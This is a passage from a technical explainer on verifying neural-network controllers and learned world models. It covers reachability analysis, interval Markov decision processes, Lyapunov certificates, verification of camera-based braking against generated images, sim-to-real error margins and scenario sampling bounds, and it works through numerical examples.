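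x² = 1 + 0.2z + 0.01z², which lies in 1 + 0.2z + [0, 0.01].

Subtracting 2x = 2 + 0.2z cancels z and leaves −1 + [0, 0.01]. This is the exact range, and it is 80 times narrower than the interval result.

Many physical models are differential equations. For these, DiffReach finds the error interval by guessing and checking. It inserts a guessed interval into the equation and integrates. If the resulting interval lies inside the guess, the guess is valid. For example, the solution of x′ = x with x(0) = 1 can be approximated by 1 + t over a time of 0.1. If the guessed error is between 0 and 0.01, integration gives an error of at most 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006, so the guess is valid. Repeating the step with 0.006 lowers the limit to 0.0056. The true error is at most 0.0052.

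For neural networks, DiffReach uses the linear bounds of CROWN. CROWN's lower and upper bounds usually have different slopes, so they don't form a Taylor model, which is one polynomial plus an interval. DiffReach therefore makes them share a slope. For a ReLU with an input t between −1 and 1, the lines 0.5t and 0.5t + 0.5 enclose the output in 0.5t + [0, 0.5]. The shared slope can loosen the bounds, but the output is a Taylor model that the next step can use directly. Earlier tools that combined the two techniques typically turned the Taylor model into a box before each network, which reintroduces the problem from the rotation example.

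Shen and Chou allow only linear polynomials, sometimes with a few extra terms that involve time. For a system with 72 coordinates, the linear part has 72 × 73 = 5,256 coefficients, while a full set of quadratic terms would add almost 200,000. Because the polynomials have a fixed, modest size, a graphics processor can handle many reachable sets at once. The calculation is also differentiable, so an optimizer can compute how a small change in an action or a network weight would change the size of the reachable set.

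In a ten-step test on a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a version of CROWN that bounds all the steps together, though its sets were slightly looser.

### What the planner certifies and what it penalizes

Shen and Chou write the planning problem as

min over u of the total cost of the predicted path, subject to G(Rₜ(u)) ≥ 0 at every step t.

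Here u is the sequence of actions, and Rₜ(u) is DiffReach's bound on the reachable set when each coordinate of the starting state may be off by up to ε. The function G is nonnegative if every state in the set is acceptable, for example if the whole set is clear of an obstacle. The constraint is robust, with the plan as the decision and the starting error as the disturbance. The uncertainty set doesn't include disturbances that arrive partway through the plan. The robot handles those with model predictive control, in which it carries out only the first few actions, measures its state again and makes a new plan.

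The planner does not solve this problem exactly. It samples many action sequences and gives each the score

cost of the predicted path + C · max(0, −G(Rₜ(u))),

where C sets the weight of the penalty. The sequence with the lowest score wins, after some gradient steps if time allows. Suppose one plan costs 5 but violates the constraint by 0.02, and another costs 9 and satisfies it. With C = 100 the first plan scores 7 and wins. With C = 1,000 it scores 25 and loses. If every sampled plan violates the constraint, the planner still returns one of them.

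The reachable sets are sound because they contain every state the model can reach from the starting box under the given actions. If the chosen plan has zero penalty, it is proved safe in the model. A planner could check the penalty before moving and stop the robot if it is positive, but the score alone does not include this check.

The proof also covers only the learned model. For the drone in Shen and Chou's experiments, the planning network predicts only the three position coordinates, while the full physical model has 12 variables because it also includes velocities, tilt angles and rotation rates. They note that the planner could add a calibrated margin for model error to the reachable sets.

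### Pushing and flying

In one task a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target while keeping it out of a forbidden area. In the other, a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, flies around a spherical obstacle. Shen and Chou compared three planners:

- The reachability planner, with a model trained to have small reachable sets.
- An ordinary planner with the same model.
- An ordinary planner with an ordinarily trained model.

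The special training minimizes the usual prediction loss plus a penalty on the total width of the reachable sets. This made the sets much smaller and the predictions only slightly worse.

For pushing, the disturbances were up to 0.05 in planning and 0.015 in low-level control. For the quadrotor, they were up to 0.3 and 0.1. With small disturbances or none, all three planners did about equally well. With large ones, the reachability planner succeeded more often, and the ordinary planner with the ordinary model did much worse, especially on the quadrotor. In one failure it placed the pusher too close to the block, and an accidental touch knocked the block too far off course for the robot to recover. The planner with the ordinary model had the largest drop, so some of the benefit probably comes from the training and not from the reachable sets in the planner.

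On a real robot arm, planning took about 0.1 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds with gradient steps. Shen and Chou describe this hardware test as qualitative, so it shows that the method is fast enough but doesn't measure how much safer it makes the robot.

The largest test of DiffReach had 72 dimensions and computed reachable sets but did no planning. Six quadrotors flew apart while a springlike force pulled them toward the center of the group, and each starting position and velocity could be off by up to 0.05. DiffReach bounded 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges from 100,000 simulated flights. Sampling underestimates the true range, so the bounds were at most that loose on average.

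Other systems were harder. For an arm with ten joints, the bound on the hand's position after one second was 1.75 to 2 times as wide as the sampled range. Splitting the starting box into 512 pieces reduced this to about 1.5. The horizon matters even more. On the quadrotor, Shen and Chou compared the volume of the reachable set with a sampled estimate for horizons up to five times the usual one:

| Horizon | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
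|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model, step by step | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Physical model with neural controller | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| The same, with the starting box in 8 pieces | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

These medians include only the flights with finite bounds. For the physical model, the bound became infinite on 42 percent of flights, or 24 percent with splitting, so the last two rows make the method look better than it was. Shen and Chou name long horizons and systems with many contacts as open problems.

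### Branch-and-bound in search of a better plan

A verifier's bounds can also help a planner find a good plan. *BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats the planning objective as a single function of the action sequence, one that applies the learned model many times, and searches for its minimum by branch-and-bound. A plan of 20 pushes with two numbers each gives a 40-dimensional search space, which random sampling covers poorly.

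Suppose the action is a single number z and its cost is N(z), the three-neuron network from the first section. A sample at z = 0.1 has a cost of 0.1. The planner splits the interval at −0.5, and bound propagation shows that the cost on the left piece is at least 0.5. Every action there has a higher cost than the sample, so the planner discards that piece and draws its remaining samples from the right one, which contains the minimum.

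BaB-ND uses bounds only to decide where to look for a plan, whereas a verifier returns the bound itself. Shen and colleagues therefore adapted bound propagation to long plans and combined it with a search inside the most promising regions. A bad bound can slow the search or lead to a worse plan, but it can't produce a false claim of safety because the method makes no safety claims. BaB-ND has no inner maximization; it minimizes the objective for one starting state and assumes the model's predictions are correct.

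BaB-ND found better plans than the sampling methods for pushing objects around obstacles, sorting objects and routing a rope. It also handled networks too large for a mixed-integer program. Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN itself as a planner of this kind. α,β-CROWN keeps its lower bound sound, so the user can see how far the plan might be from the best one.

### A grid with interval probabilities

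DiffReach checks one plan from one small box of starting states. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) computes a strategy for every starting state in a region, with a guaranteed lower bound on its chance of success. Each action, such as switching to a particular feedback controller, has its own neural network that predicts the next state, and normally distributed noise is added to the prediction. A typical task is to reach a destination without touching an obstacle.

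The method divides the region into cells and treats each cell as one state of a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. One extra state represents everything outside the region. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on the robot's position in the first cell, so the method computes a range for each probability, which makes the model an interval Markov decision process.

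Suppose the target cell is the interval from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and linear bounds place the network's output between 0.2 and 0.9. The robot's probability of landing in the target is highest, 0.68, if the output is at the target's center, 0.5. It is lowest, 0.54, if the output is 0.9, the possible value farthest from the center. The probability range is therefore [0.54, 0.68]. With more coordinates, the method finds the best and worst points for each in the same way and multiplies the probabilities.

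The strategy has to work for all transition probabilities within these ranges. The algorithm gives each cell a value, the guaranteed probability of completing the task from there, and updates the values step by step. Each update contains a small inner problem, which is to find the allowed probabilities that give the lowest expected value of the next cell. Suppose an action can lead to three cells:

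| Value of the cell | Allowed probability | Start with the minimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Sorting the cells by value solves this linear program. The minimum probabilities add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to distribute. The cell with value 0 comes first and can take 0.3 more, and the remaining 0.3 fits into the cell with value 0.5. The worst expected value is 0.1 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.35.

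Duality confirms the answer. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three probabilities. Because they add up to 1, the expected value p₁ + 0.5p₂ equals 0.5 + 0.5p₁ − 0.5p₃. Since p₁ is at least 0.1 and p₃ is at most 0.4, the expected value is at least 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.35. The network's nonconvexity only affects the computation of the ranges. Given those ranges, the adversary's problem can be solved exactly with little computation.

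### Rectangular uncertainty

One pass of updates can find the worst case only if the adversary can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action. Researchers call such an uncertainty set rectangular because it is a product of separate sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

A rectangular adversary chooses the dynamics separately at each state, which may be more freedom than reality allows. Suppose a robot passes two identical doors, each independently open with the same unknown probability p between 0.2 and 0.8, and its task succeeds if the first is open and the second closed. The probability of success is p(1 − p), which is never below 0.16. A rectangular adversary can set p to 0.2 at the first door and 0.8 at the second, which gives 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04. This is still a valid lower bound, but it is only a quarter of the true worst case.

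Without rectangularity, the adversary's choice of model at one state restricts its choices at others, so step-by-step updating no longer finds the worst case. The set of models in pessimistic reinforcement learning is not rectangular, because an adversary that makes the model worse in one state has less error left to use in the others.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, found a similar loss within a single step. In their example, the noise falls into one of five equally likely ranges, and range *i* moves the robot into cell *i* or *i* + 1. An interval model records only the lowest and highest probability of each cell, which are 0 and 0.2 for cells 1 and 6, and 0 and 0.4 for the others. It therefore allows the probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, although range 5 always moves the robot into cell 5 or 6 and occurs with probability 0.2. If those two cells are the goal,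 the interval model guarantees a probability of 0 of reaching it, while the correct guarantee is 0.2.

Gracia and Lahijanian's remedy keeps the group of cells for each noise range. Each range has a fixed probability, and the adversary picks the worst cell in its group. The worst expected value is the sum, over the ranges, of each range's probability times the lowest value in its group, so the inner problem no longer needs a linear program. They prove that, for the same division of states and noise, this model is never looser than the interval model. It usually needs more memory because it stores the cells in every group.

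### How the grid grows

The number of cells is the main limit on both models. With 20 cells per coordinate, two coordinates give 400 cells, three give 8,000, five give 3.2 million, and a quadrotor's 12 give about 4 × 10¹⁵. The method also needs a probability range for every pair of cells under every action.

Adams and colleagues start with a coarse grid and split only the cells that contribute most to the gap between the lower and upper bounds on success. In their three case studies, which ran on a laptop processor, the grids stayed small:

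| Coordinates | Network for each action | Cells at the end | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 layers of 20 neurons | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 | 4 layers of 50 neurons | 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 layers of 100 neurons | 15,000 | 2 hours |

In the three-coordinate case, a car overtaking an obstacle, the final grid had about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid with the same finest resolution. In the five-coordinate case, the method proved for a large part of the region that the task would almost always or almost never succeed. DiffReach handles 72 coordinates because it follows the states around a single path instead of covering the whole space.

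### Adversarial search in design, one proof at the end

Designers can avoid long chains of bounds by proving a property of a single step that implies safety at every later step. Lyapunov functions make this possible. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like an energy. If every step from a set of states reduces V by a fixed fraction κ and stays in the set, then V shrinks toward zero and the system converges to the goal. A verifier only has to check one step, for all states in the set:

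V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state).

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a neural controller together with the Lyapunov function V. Some earlier methods ran a slow exact solver throughout training to look for states that violate the Lyapunov condition. Yang and colleagues search with adversarial attacks, which take less compute, and run the verifier α,β-CROWN only after training ends. If the attacks miss a violation, the final check either finds it or ends without a proof, and the designer can certify a smaller set of states or train again. As long as the verifier is correct, a weak search can waste time or reduce performance but can't lead to a false guarantee.

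The verifier, α,β-CROWN, works on boxes, but the safe set S contains only the states in a box B where V is below some limit ρ. In the final check, Yang and colleagues therefore verify that for every state in B, either V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in B, or V is at least ρ, so the state is outside S. A bisection then finds the largest ρ that passes.

One example of the gain is a point in the plane whose controller multiplies both coordinates by 0.9 at each step. Here V is the squared distance from the origin, B is the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, and every state in B converges to the goal. Earlier methods certified only the largest level set of V that fits inside B, a circle with 79 percent of the square's area, whereas the new condition certifies the whole square.

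Near the goal, V and the margin in the condition are both close to zero, so even a slightly loose bound can prevent a proof. Yang and colleagues make the verifier split the box at the goal. In a code example, Li and colleagues instead accept a violation of up to 10⁻⁶. With κ = 0.1, V can then settle anywhere below 10⁻⁵, so the proof shows convergence to a tiny region around the goal.

With this method Yang and colleagues certified a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle, not the speed. Its motor has at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. A second network estimates the full state, and the proof must also cover its errors, which doubles the coordinates from two to four. They also certified a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They describe these results as the first formal guarantees for neural controllers that do not observe the full state.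 The only uncertainty in these proofs is the starting state.

Li and colleagues extend the condition to disturbances that act at every step. If a disturbance w can raise V by at most ν, it is enough to prove that

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state) + ν.

If V is at most ρ at one step, it is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν at the next, which is no more than ρ if ν/κ ≤ ρ. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, ρ must be at least 0.5 for this bound to keep the state in the set. The verifier has to check all combinations of state and disturbance, so each component of the disturbance adds a dimension to the box it checks.

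*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) also separates training from verification, for systems with disturbances. Training searches for harmful combinations of states and disturbances until it finds no violation for a set number of consecutive rounds. α,β-CROWN then verifies the result and uses bisection to find the largest certified region. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) includes part of the verification in training, so that the network learns to satisfy a sound bound as well as to resist attacks.

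Nath and colleagues apply the idea to planners with millions of parameters, which no verifier can handle. The large planner proposes paths, and a small network of at most 100 neurons steers the robot along them. Before the robot moves, the researchers bound the closed-loop behavior along each path for all allowed starting states and disturbances, and store only the paths that pass. The robot then chooses among the stored paths to imitate the original planner. The proof never involves the large network, so the method works equally well with diffusion models and vision-language models. It requires knowing the robot's dynamics and a limit on the disturbances in advance.

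## Automatic braking checked against generated camera images

A robot that plans with learned dynamics can usually measure its position and speed directly. A car with automatic braking can measure its speed, but it has to estimate its distance to an obstacle from a camera image, so a model of its future must also predict what the camera will see. Researchers train an image generator to do this, connect it to the car's controller, and try to prove that the car stops in time for every image the generator can make. In 2026 a team used this method to determine, for every starting state in a small braking benchmark, whether the car always stops in time. The proofs cover only generated images, and no theorem extends them to images from a real camera.

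### Generated images of a runway

The uncertainty sets for image classifiers contained every small change to the pixels of one photograph. They do not describe what a moving camera sees, because a shadow or a skid mark can change many pixels by a lot. Nobody can write down the set of all images that look like a runway, so *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with the set of images a network can generate. Researchers call such a stand-in for a camera a perception surrogate.

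Their example was a small aircraft that taxis at 5 meters per second and steers by a camera on its wing. Its state has two coordinates, the distance from the centerline and the heading error. The team recorded 10,000 images in a flight simulator, shrank them to 8 × 16 gray pixels and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator received the state and two numbers called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centerline is in view.

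The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two networks form a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. A verifier can bound the steering command over a box of values for those inputs. The team divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there, whichever images the generator produces.

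The choice of latent box affects what this result means. The generator often made images with artifacts near the edges of the box, so the team cut each latent's range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36 percent of the box. They found that the cut did not noticeably increase the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. But the latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which runway conditions the smaller box leaves out.

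### The braking benchmark

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, introduced a harder test in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The camera images have 32 × 32 pixels. One network estimates the distance d from the image, and another turns this estimate and the true speed v into a braking command u between 0 and 1, 20 times a second. The car then moves according to

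d_next = d − 0.05v and v_next = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

The grid has 100 × 100 cells and covers distances from 0 to 60 meters and speeds from 0 to 30 meters per second. A cell is safe if the car, starting from any state in it, stops before the distance d reaches zero for every image the GAN can produce.

The earlier method bounds one step at a time and records only which cells the car might be in. It cannot prove safety even for the easiest cell, with distances from 59.4 to 60 meters and speeds below 0.3. The car moves at most 0.015 meters per step, but from the edge closest to the obstacle it can cross into the next cell. The method then allows the car to be anywhere in that cell, including its closest edge, so the car may cross again on the next step. After about 100 steps, the method cannot rule out that the car has reached the obstacle.

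Cai and colleagues reduced this error by treating several control steps as one large network. They added the equations of motion as a final layer so the verifier keeps the connection between each state and the command it leads to. On the taxiing problem, analyzing two steps at a time reduced the final region from 661 cells to 240. On the braking problem, they proved no cells safe with one step at a time, 384 with two, and 2,669 with three. Simulation found failures in 3,463 cells, leaving 3,868 undecided. A fourth step would have made the network too large to analyze in practice.

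A slower controller was easier to verify. At 10 commands per second only 7.4 percent of the cells stayed open, and at five only 3.5 percent, although simulation found slightly more failures. The car moves farther between commands, so it crosses more of a cell before the method forgets where in the cell it was. (In the paper's appendix, the cell counts for 5 and 20 commands per second appear under each other's labels.)

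These proofs also cover very little visual variation. The braking GAN's four latents follow a standard normal distribution in training, but the verification allows each to vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. All four fall in that range in about one of every 250 million random draws.

### A generator without random inputs

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed the latents in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. Their generator, which they call a world model, turns each state into exactly one image of 96 × 96 pixels. It therefore needs no arbitrary box of latent values, and the reachable sets stay much smaller.

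The generator was trained to reduce two errors. One is the difference between the generated and true images, with extra weight on dark pixels, which usually belong to the object that matters. The other is the difference between the controller's commands for the two images. On three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, this generator made it possible to prove success for a larger share of the states that reach the goal than a GAN did. On the cart problem, the share was 85 percent, compared with 76 percent for the GAN.

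The drawback is that the generator now makes only one image of each scene. That image is the same at noon and at dusk, so a proof doesn't show how the controller responds to a change of light.

### Latents with a physical meaning

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) kept the latents but tied them to measurable conditions. Their color version of the braking benchmark has one latent, the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 240 drives in the driving simulator CARLA, each with the sun at a fixed altitude, and trained the generator to reproduce every frame from its distance, speed and sun altitude.

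The generator is a small decoder. A linear layer turns the state into a coarse 4 × 4 grid with 32 numbers per position, and three further stages each double the resolution until the image has 32 × 32 pixels. The latents enter only near the end, through the operation

h_new = (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

where h is a channel of the image or of the layer before it, and γ and β are linear functions of the latents z. The state thus fixes the shapes in the picture, and the sun rescales and shifts their brightness. The whole network has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

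Verifiers can bound each of these operations. The design avoids layer normalization, a common component that divides by a number computed from the input, because the available bounds on such divisions are loose. The only unusual step is multiplying γ(z) by h. A verifier encloses the result between planes, with an error of at most a quarter of the product of the two factors' ranges. If h varies by 0.2 within a cell and γ by 1, the error is at most 0.05, and halving either range halves this limit. Using few latents and small cells therefore keeps the bounds tight.

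During verification the latent may take any value in its box at every step, so a proof also covers a sun that jumps from the horizon to the zenith within 0.05 seconds. The guarantee remains valid but is more conservative than necessary, as it was for the robot at two identical doors. It does not cover rain, fog or traffic, and it assumes the car follows the equations of motion exactly.

### How the procedure settles a cell

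Akinwande and colleagues start with the cheapest test and pass on only the cells that it does not settle.

1. Sampling looks for failures. The program simulates 5,000 random starts and latent values per cell, followed by a more targeted search. If one run ends in a collision and a more precise calculation confirms it, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
2. Forward analysis bounds the car's distance and speed step by step. The cell is safe if the upper bound on speed reaches zero while the lower bound on distance is still positive.
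3. Refinement tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of the linear relaxations and by splitting the cell into as many as 36 parts (144 in three difficult cases). It can also split on whether a neuron is on or off.
4. Multi-step analysis bounds several control steps together, as Cai and colleagues did.
5. Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes which states could still lead to it in the remaining time. If the forward bounds at some step lie entirely outside this set, the cell is safe.

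The equations of motion give a simple example of the last step. Suppose the forward bounds show that the car is at least 20 meters away and moving at no more than 8 meters per second. Even without braking, it would stop within 13 meters, so it cannot collide, whatever the camera shows afterwards.

The team ran the procedure on the grayscale GAN that Cai and colleagues had released, and on their own generator for the color version:

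| | Grayscale, GAN from 2024 | Color, new generator |
|---|---|---|
| Failure found by sampling | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved after refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by multi-step analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Total proved safe | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Open | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

All cells in the grayscale benchmark are now solved, including the 3,868 that were open in 2024. This result uses the old GAN with its tiny latent box, so it demonstrates the procedure but gives little evidence about the new generator. In the color benchmark, the team had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells. They expect the full color benchmark to take about 3,600 GPU-hours, because the last fifth of the grayscale cells took 880 of the 1,043 hours.

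### Cells where the camera matters

Even without braking, the car loses 2.53 meters per second of speed every second, and by the equations above it stops in time from every state in about 3,775 cells. Another 3,300 or so cells contain a state from which the car collides even with full braking from the first step. For only the remaining 2,900 or so cells, whether the car stops in time from every state depends on the controller, and therefore on the images.

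Backward analysis proved 3,774 grayscale cells safe, almost the same number as are safe without brakes, and these include all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had proved. So the earlier proofs at 20 commands per second probably included no cells where the camera made a difference. The new procedure proved about 2,760 such cells safe and found failures in about 150. The drop in open cells from 3,868 to zero greatly understates this advance.

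The same count makes the color result look weaker. If the 4,677 proved cells include all those that are safe without brakes, only about 900 of the proofs depend on the camera, and more than 60 percent of the cells where the camera matters were still unresolved.

### The cost of size and of attention

The grayscale result took the equivalent of 43 days on one GPU, for a state with two dimensions and images of 1,024 pixels. If the obstacle could also move, its speed would add a third dimension. Dividing the range of speeds into 100 parts would multiply the number of cells by 100, and at the same time per cell, the proof would take about 12 years on one GPU.

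A later version of the paper by Geng and colleagues includes a four-dimensional braking system, which adds uncertainty about brake strength. After 800 seconds of computing, 56 percent of its starting states were still undecided. On average, the generator and controller caused 67 to 78 percent of the looseness in the bounds for the four test systems, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, raise the cost further because their bounds are loose. The released color benchmark estimates distance with an attention network, which Akinwande and colleagues replaced with a convolutional one, a simpler type of image network. They then compared three distance estimators with a budget of 10 GPU-hours each:

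| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, as released | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate estimator took the most compute to verify, about one GPU-hour per cell. Cai and colleagues had found a similar difference on a benchmark with a slower controller, which issues 10 commands per second. Verification there took about 3,600 GPU-hours for the version with attention and 374 for the convolutional one. Akinwande and colleagues list the 374 hours next to their own 1,043, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 374 hours are for the slower controller.

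### How close the images are

A proof about generated images is useful for a real car only if the controller would react to real images in the same way. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces. Their evidence is a measurement of image quality on frames that the generator did not see in training:

| Benchmark | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error (0 is perfect) | Structural similarity (1 is perfect) |
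|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Grayscale | New | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Color | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Color | New | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The new generators are smaller than the GANs, and their images are closer to the test frames. The comparison somewhat favors the new generators, because the color generator received each frame's true sun altitude while the GANs ran with their latents fixed at zero. The GANs may also have been trained on different scenes, since Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images.

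A small average pixel error does not limit the error in the braking command. The best pixel error for the braking benchmark, 0.118, corresponds to about 30 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, and adversarial changes of 8 levels are enough to fool ordinary classifiers. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because an adversary chooses the most harmful change and a generator's errors are not chosen that way. Still, it shows why the difference in commands, which Geng and colleagues included in their training, is a more relevant measure than pixel error. A generator trained on commands, however, fits one particular controller, so a new controller would need a new generator.

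All of these experiments use simulated camera images, so a close match to CARLA's images is at best weak evidence of a match to photographs of a road.

### Adding a margin for the difference

One way to carry a proof over to the real system is to measure how far the real system strays from the model and widen the reachable set by that amount. Geng and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound on the next one. For each pair of runs, they start the real and modeled systems from the same random state and record the largest distance between them. From 99 pairs, they take the 95th smallest distance. A new pair from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so its distance is at most this value with probability at least 95 percent. The method needs no knowledge of the camera, but a 95 percent bound requires at least 19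 pairs of runs.

The margin can take up most of the room for a proof. These are the shares of goal-reaching cells that the method could prove:

| System | Margin | Proved without margin | Proved with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| Cart with pole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

The pole must stay within 12 degrees (0.21 radians) of vertical, so a margin of 0.093 leaves only 0.116 on each side. Part of this loss is avoidable. The distance between two runs is the sum of the differences in all coordinates, and the method widens the range of the angle by that whole sum, even if most of the difference was in the speed.

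The 95 percent also refers to a random start from the whole region. In the cart problem, the other 5 percent of starts could fill 180 of the 3,600 cells, so the probability does not apply to each proved cell. In the later version of their paper, Geng and colleagues drop the margin and leave transfer to the real system for future work.

The margin can also be placed elsewhere in the loop. A web page from a University of Florida lab describes a choice between bounding the error in perception and bounding the error in commands. If the distance estimate is within half a meter of the truth with a known probability, a verifier can work with that range and skip the images. The network can then be any size, because the verifier doesn't have to compute bounds through it. The error may grow with distance or over time, so a single bound for all states would be either unsafe or too cautious. *Towards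 Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* uses ranges of probabilities for the perception errors, as the grid models for robots do, and checks those ranges again while the system runs.

A margin that depends on the state avoids the waste. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, construct such a margin for the difference between simple equations of motion and a detailed simulator. They run the simulator many times from each of a set of sample states, average the results, and fit a smooth function that lies above all the measured gaps. They then add Lε + δ, where ε is the largest distance from any state to the nearest sample, L limits how fast the relevant functions can change, and δ allows for errors in the averages. With L = 3 and ε = 0.01, the Lε term adds 0.03 to the margin.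 A controller for the simple equations then treats the total as a disturbance that it must withstand.

They included randomness because a controller built with an earlier margin, which assumed that the simulator always gives the same result, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. But the new margin bounds only the gap in the average next state, and a single run can land farther away. The proof also bounds the averaging error for only one state and command at a time. Covering all samples together requires adding up the failure probabilities, so the stated confidence is too high unless the team runs the simulator many more times.

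*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) gives a worst-case bound instead of a probabilistic one. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, then its value at any input is within L·r of its value at a measured input a distance r away. With L = 2 and r = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.2, and the bound grows with distance from the data. The bound is certain to hold if L is right, but nobody knows L for a camera and a neural network, and an estimate from data can be too low where a small change in the image causes a large change in the command.

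All of these margins describe the conditions in which the data were collected. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that a deployed system must therefore keep checking whether its assumptions still hold, for instance when visibility gets worse. Part of this check is easy when the latents are physical, because a car can look up the sun's altitude and tell whether it lies in the proved range, but it can't measure the latents of a GAN. The car would also need another way to detect rain or a dirty lens, which fall outside the color benchmark's box.

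## Simulators that can only be run and sampled

The braking proofs were possible because the image generators were small and used only operations that a verifier can bound. Video models are far larger, and a commercial simulator may be a closed program. In either case, an engineer can only choose an input, run the model and read the result. Random sampling still gives a guaranteed bound on how often the harm exceeds a buffer, but not on how large the harm can get.

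### Fifty-nine random runs

Suppose the operator from the first section can run the three-neuron network N but cannot see its formula. The operator draws 59 disturbances at random from [−1, 1], runs N on each, and sets the buffer b to the largest result. With 95 percent confidence, the result will exceed b on at most 5 percent of future draws.

To prove this, let q be the level that exactly 5 percent of draws exceed. The buffer is below q only if all 59 results are. Each result is below q with probability 0.95, so the probability that all 59 are is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. With 58 draws it would be 0.051, just over the 0.05 limit.

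For N, the level q is 1.38, and the procedure returns a buffer of 1.46 on average. The buffer is almost certain to be slightly below the true maximum of 1.5. About one operator in 20 would draw a sample that gives a buffer that more than 5 percent of future draws exceed.

*The scenario approach to robust control design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) turns a robust design problem into a finite one by replacing "for all z in Z" with one constraint for each random sample, or scenario. The paper gives a formula for the number of samples needed. With this method, many control problems that are hard to solve robustly can be solved in polynomial time. The designer settles for robustness against the large majority of situations instead of all of them, and chooses how large that majority must be (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009).

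For a single buffer, the number of runs n must satisfy (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β, where ε is the allowed share of violations and 1 − β is the confidence:

| Violations at most | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 13.8 million |

Raising the confidence level requires few extra runs, but lowering the violation rate requires many. The photonic simulator needs 0.7 seconds per run, so 59 runs take less than a minute and 3 million take 24 days. The number of runs required does not depend on how many inputs the model has or how it works inside, which is not true of any bound-propagation method.

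### What the percentage leaves out

Suppose N also had a spike of height 100 over an interval of width 0.001. Fifty-nine draws would miss the spike 97 percent of the time. The guarantee would still be correct, because far fewer than 5 percent of draws would land on the spike.

The photonic experiment shows the same thing on a real simulator. Gradient ascent found a placement error that degraded the design more than any of the 30,000 random errors did. If those random errors were independent, then with 95 percent confidence at most 0.01 percent of errors drawn the same way would be worse than the worst of them.

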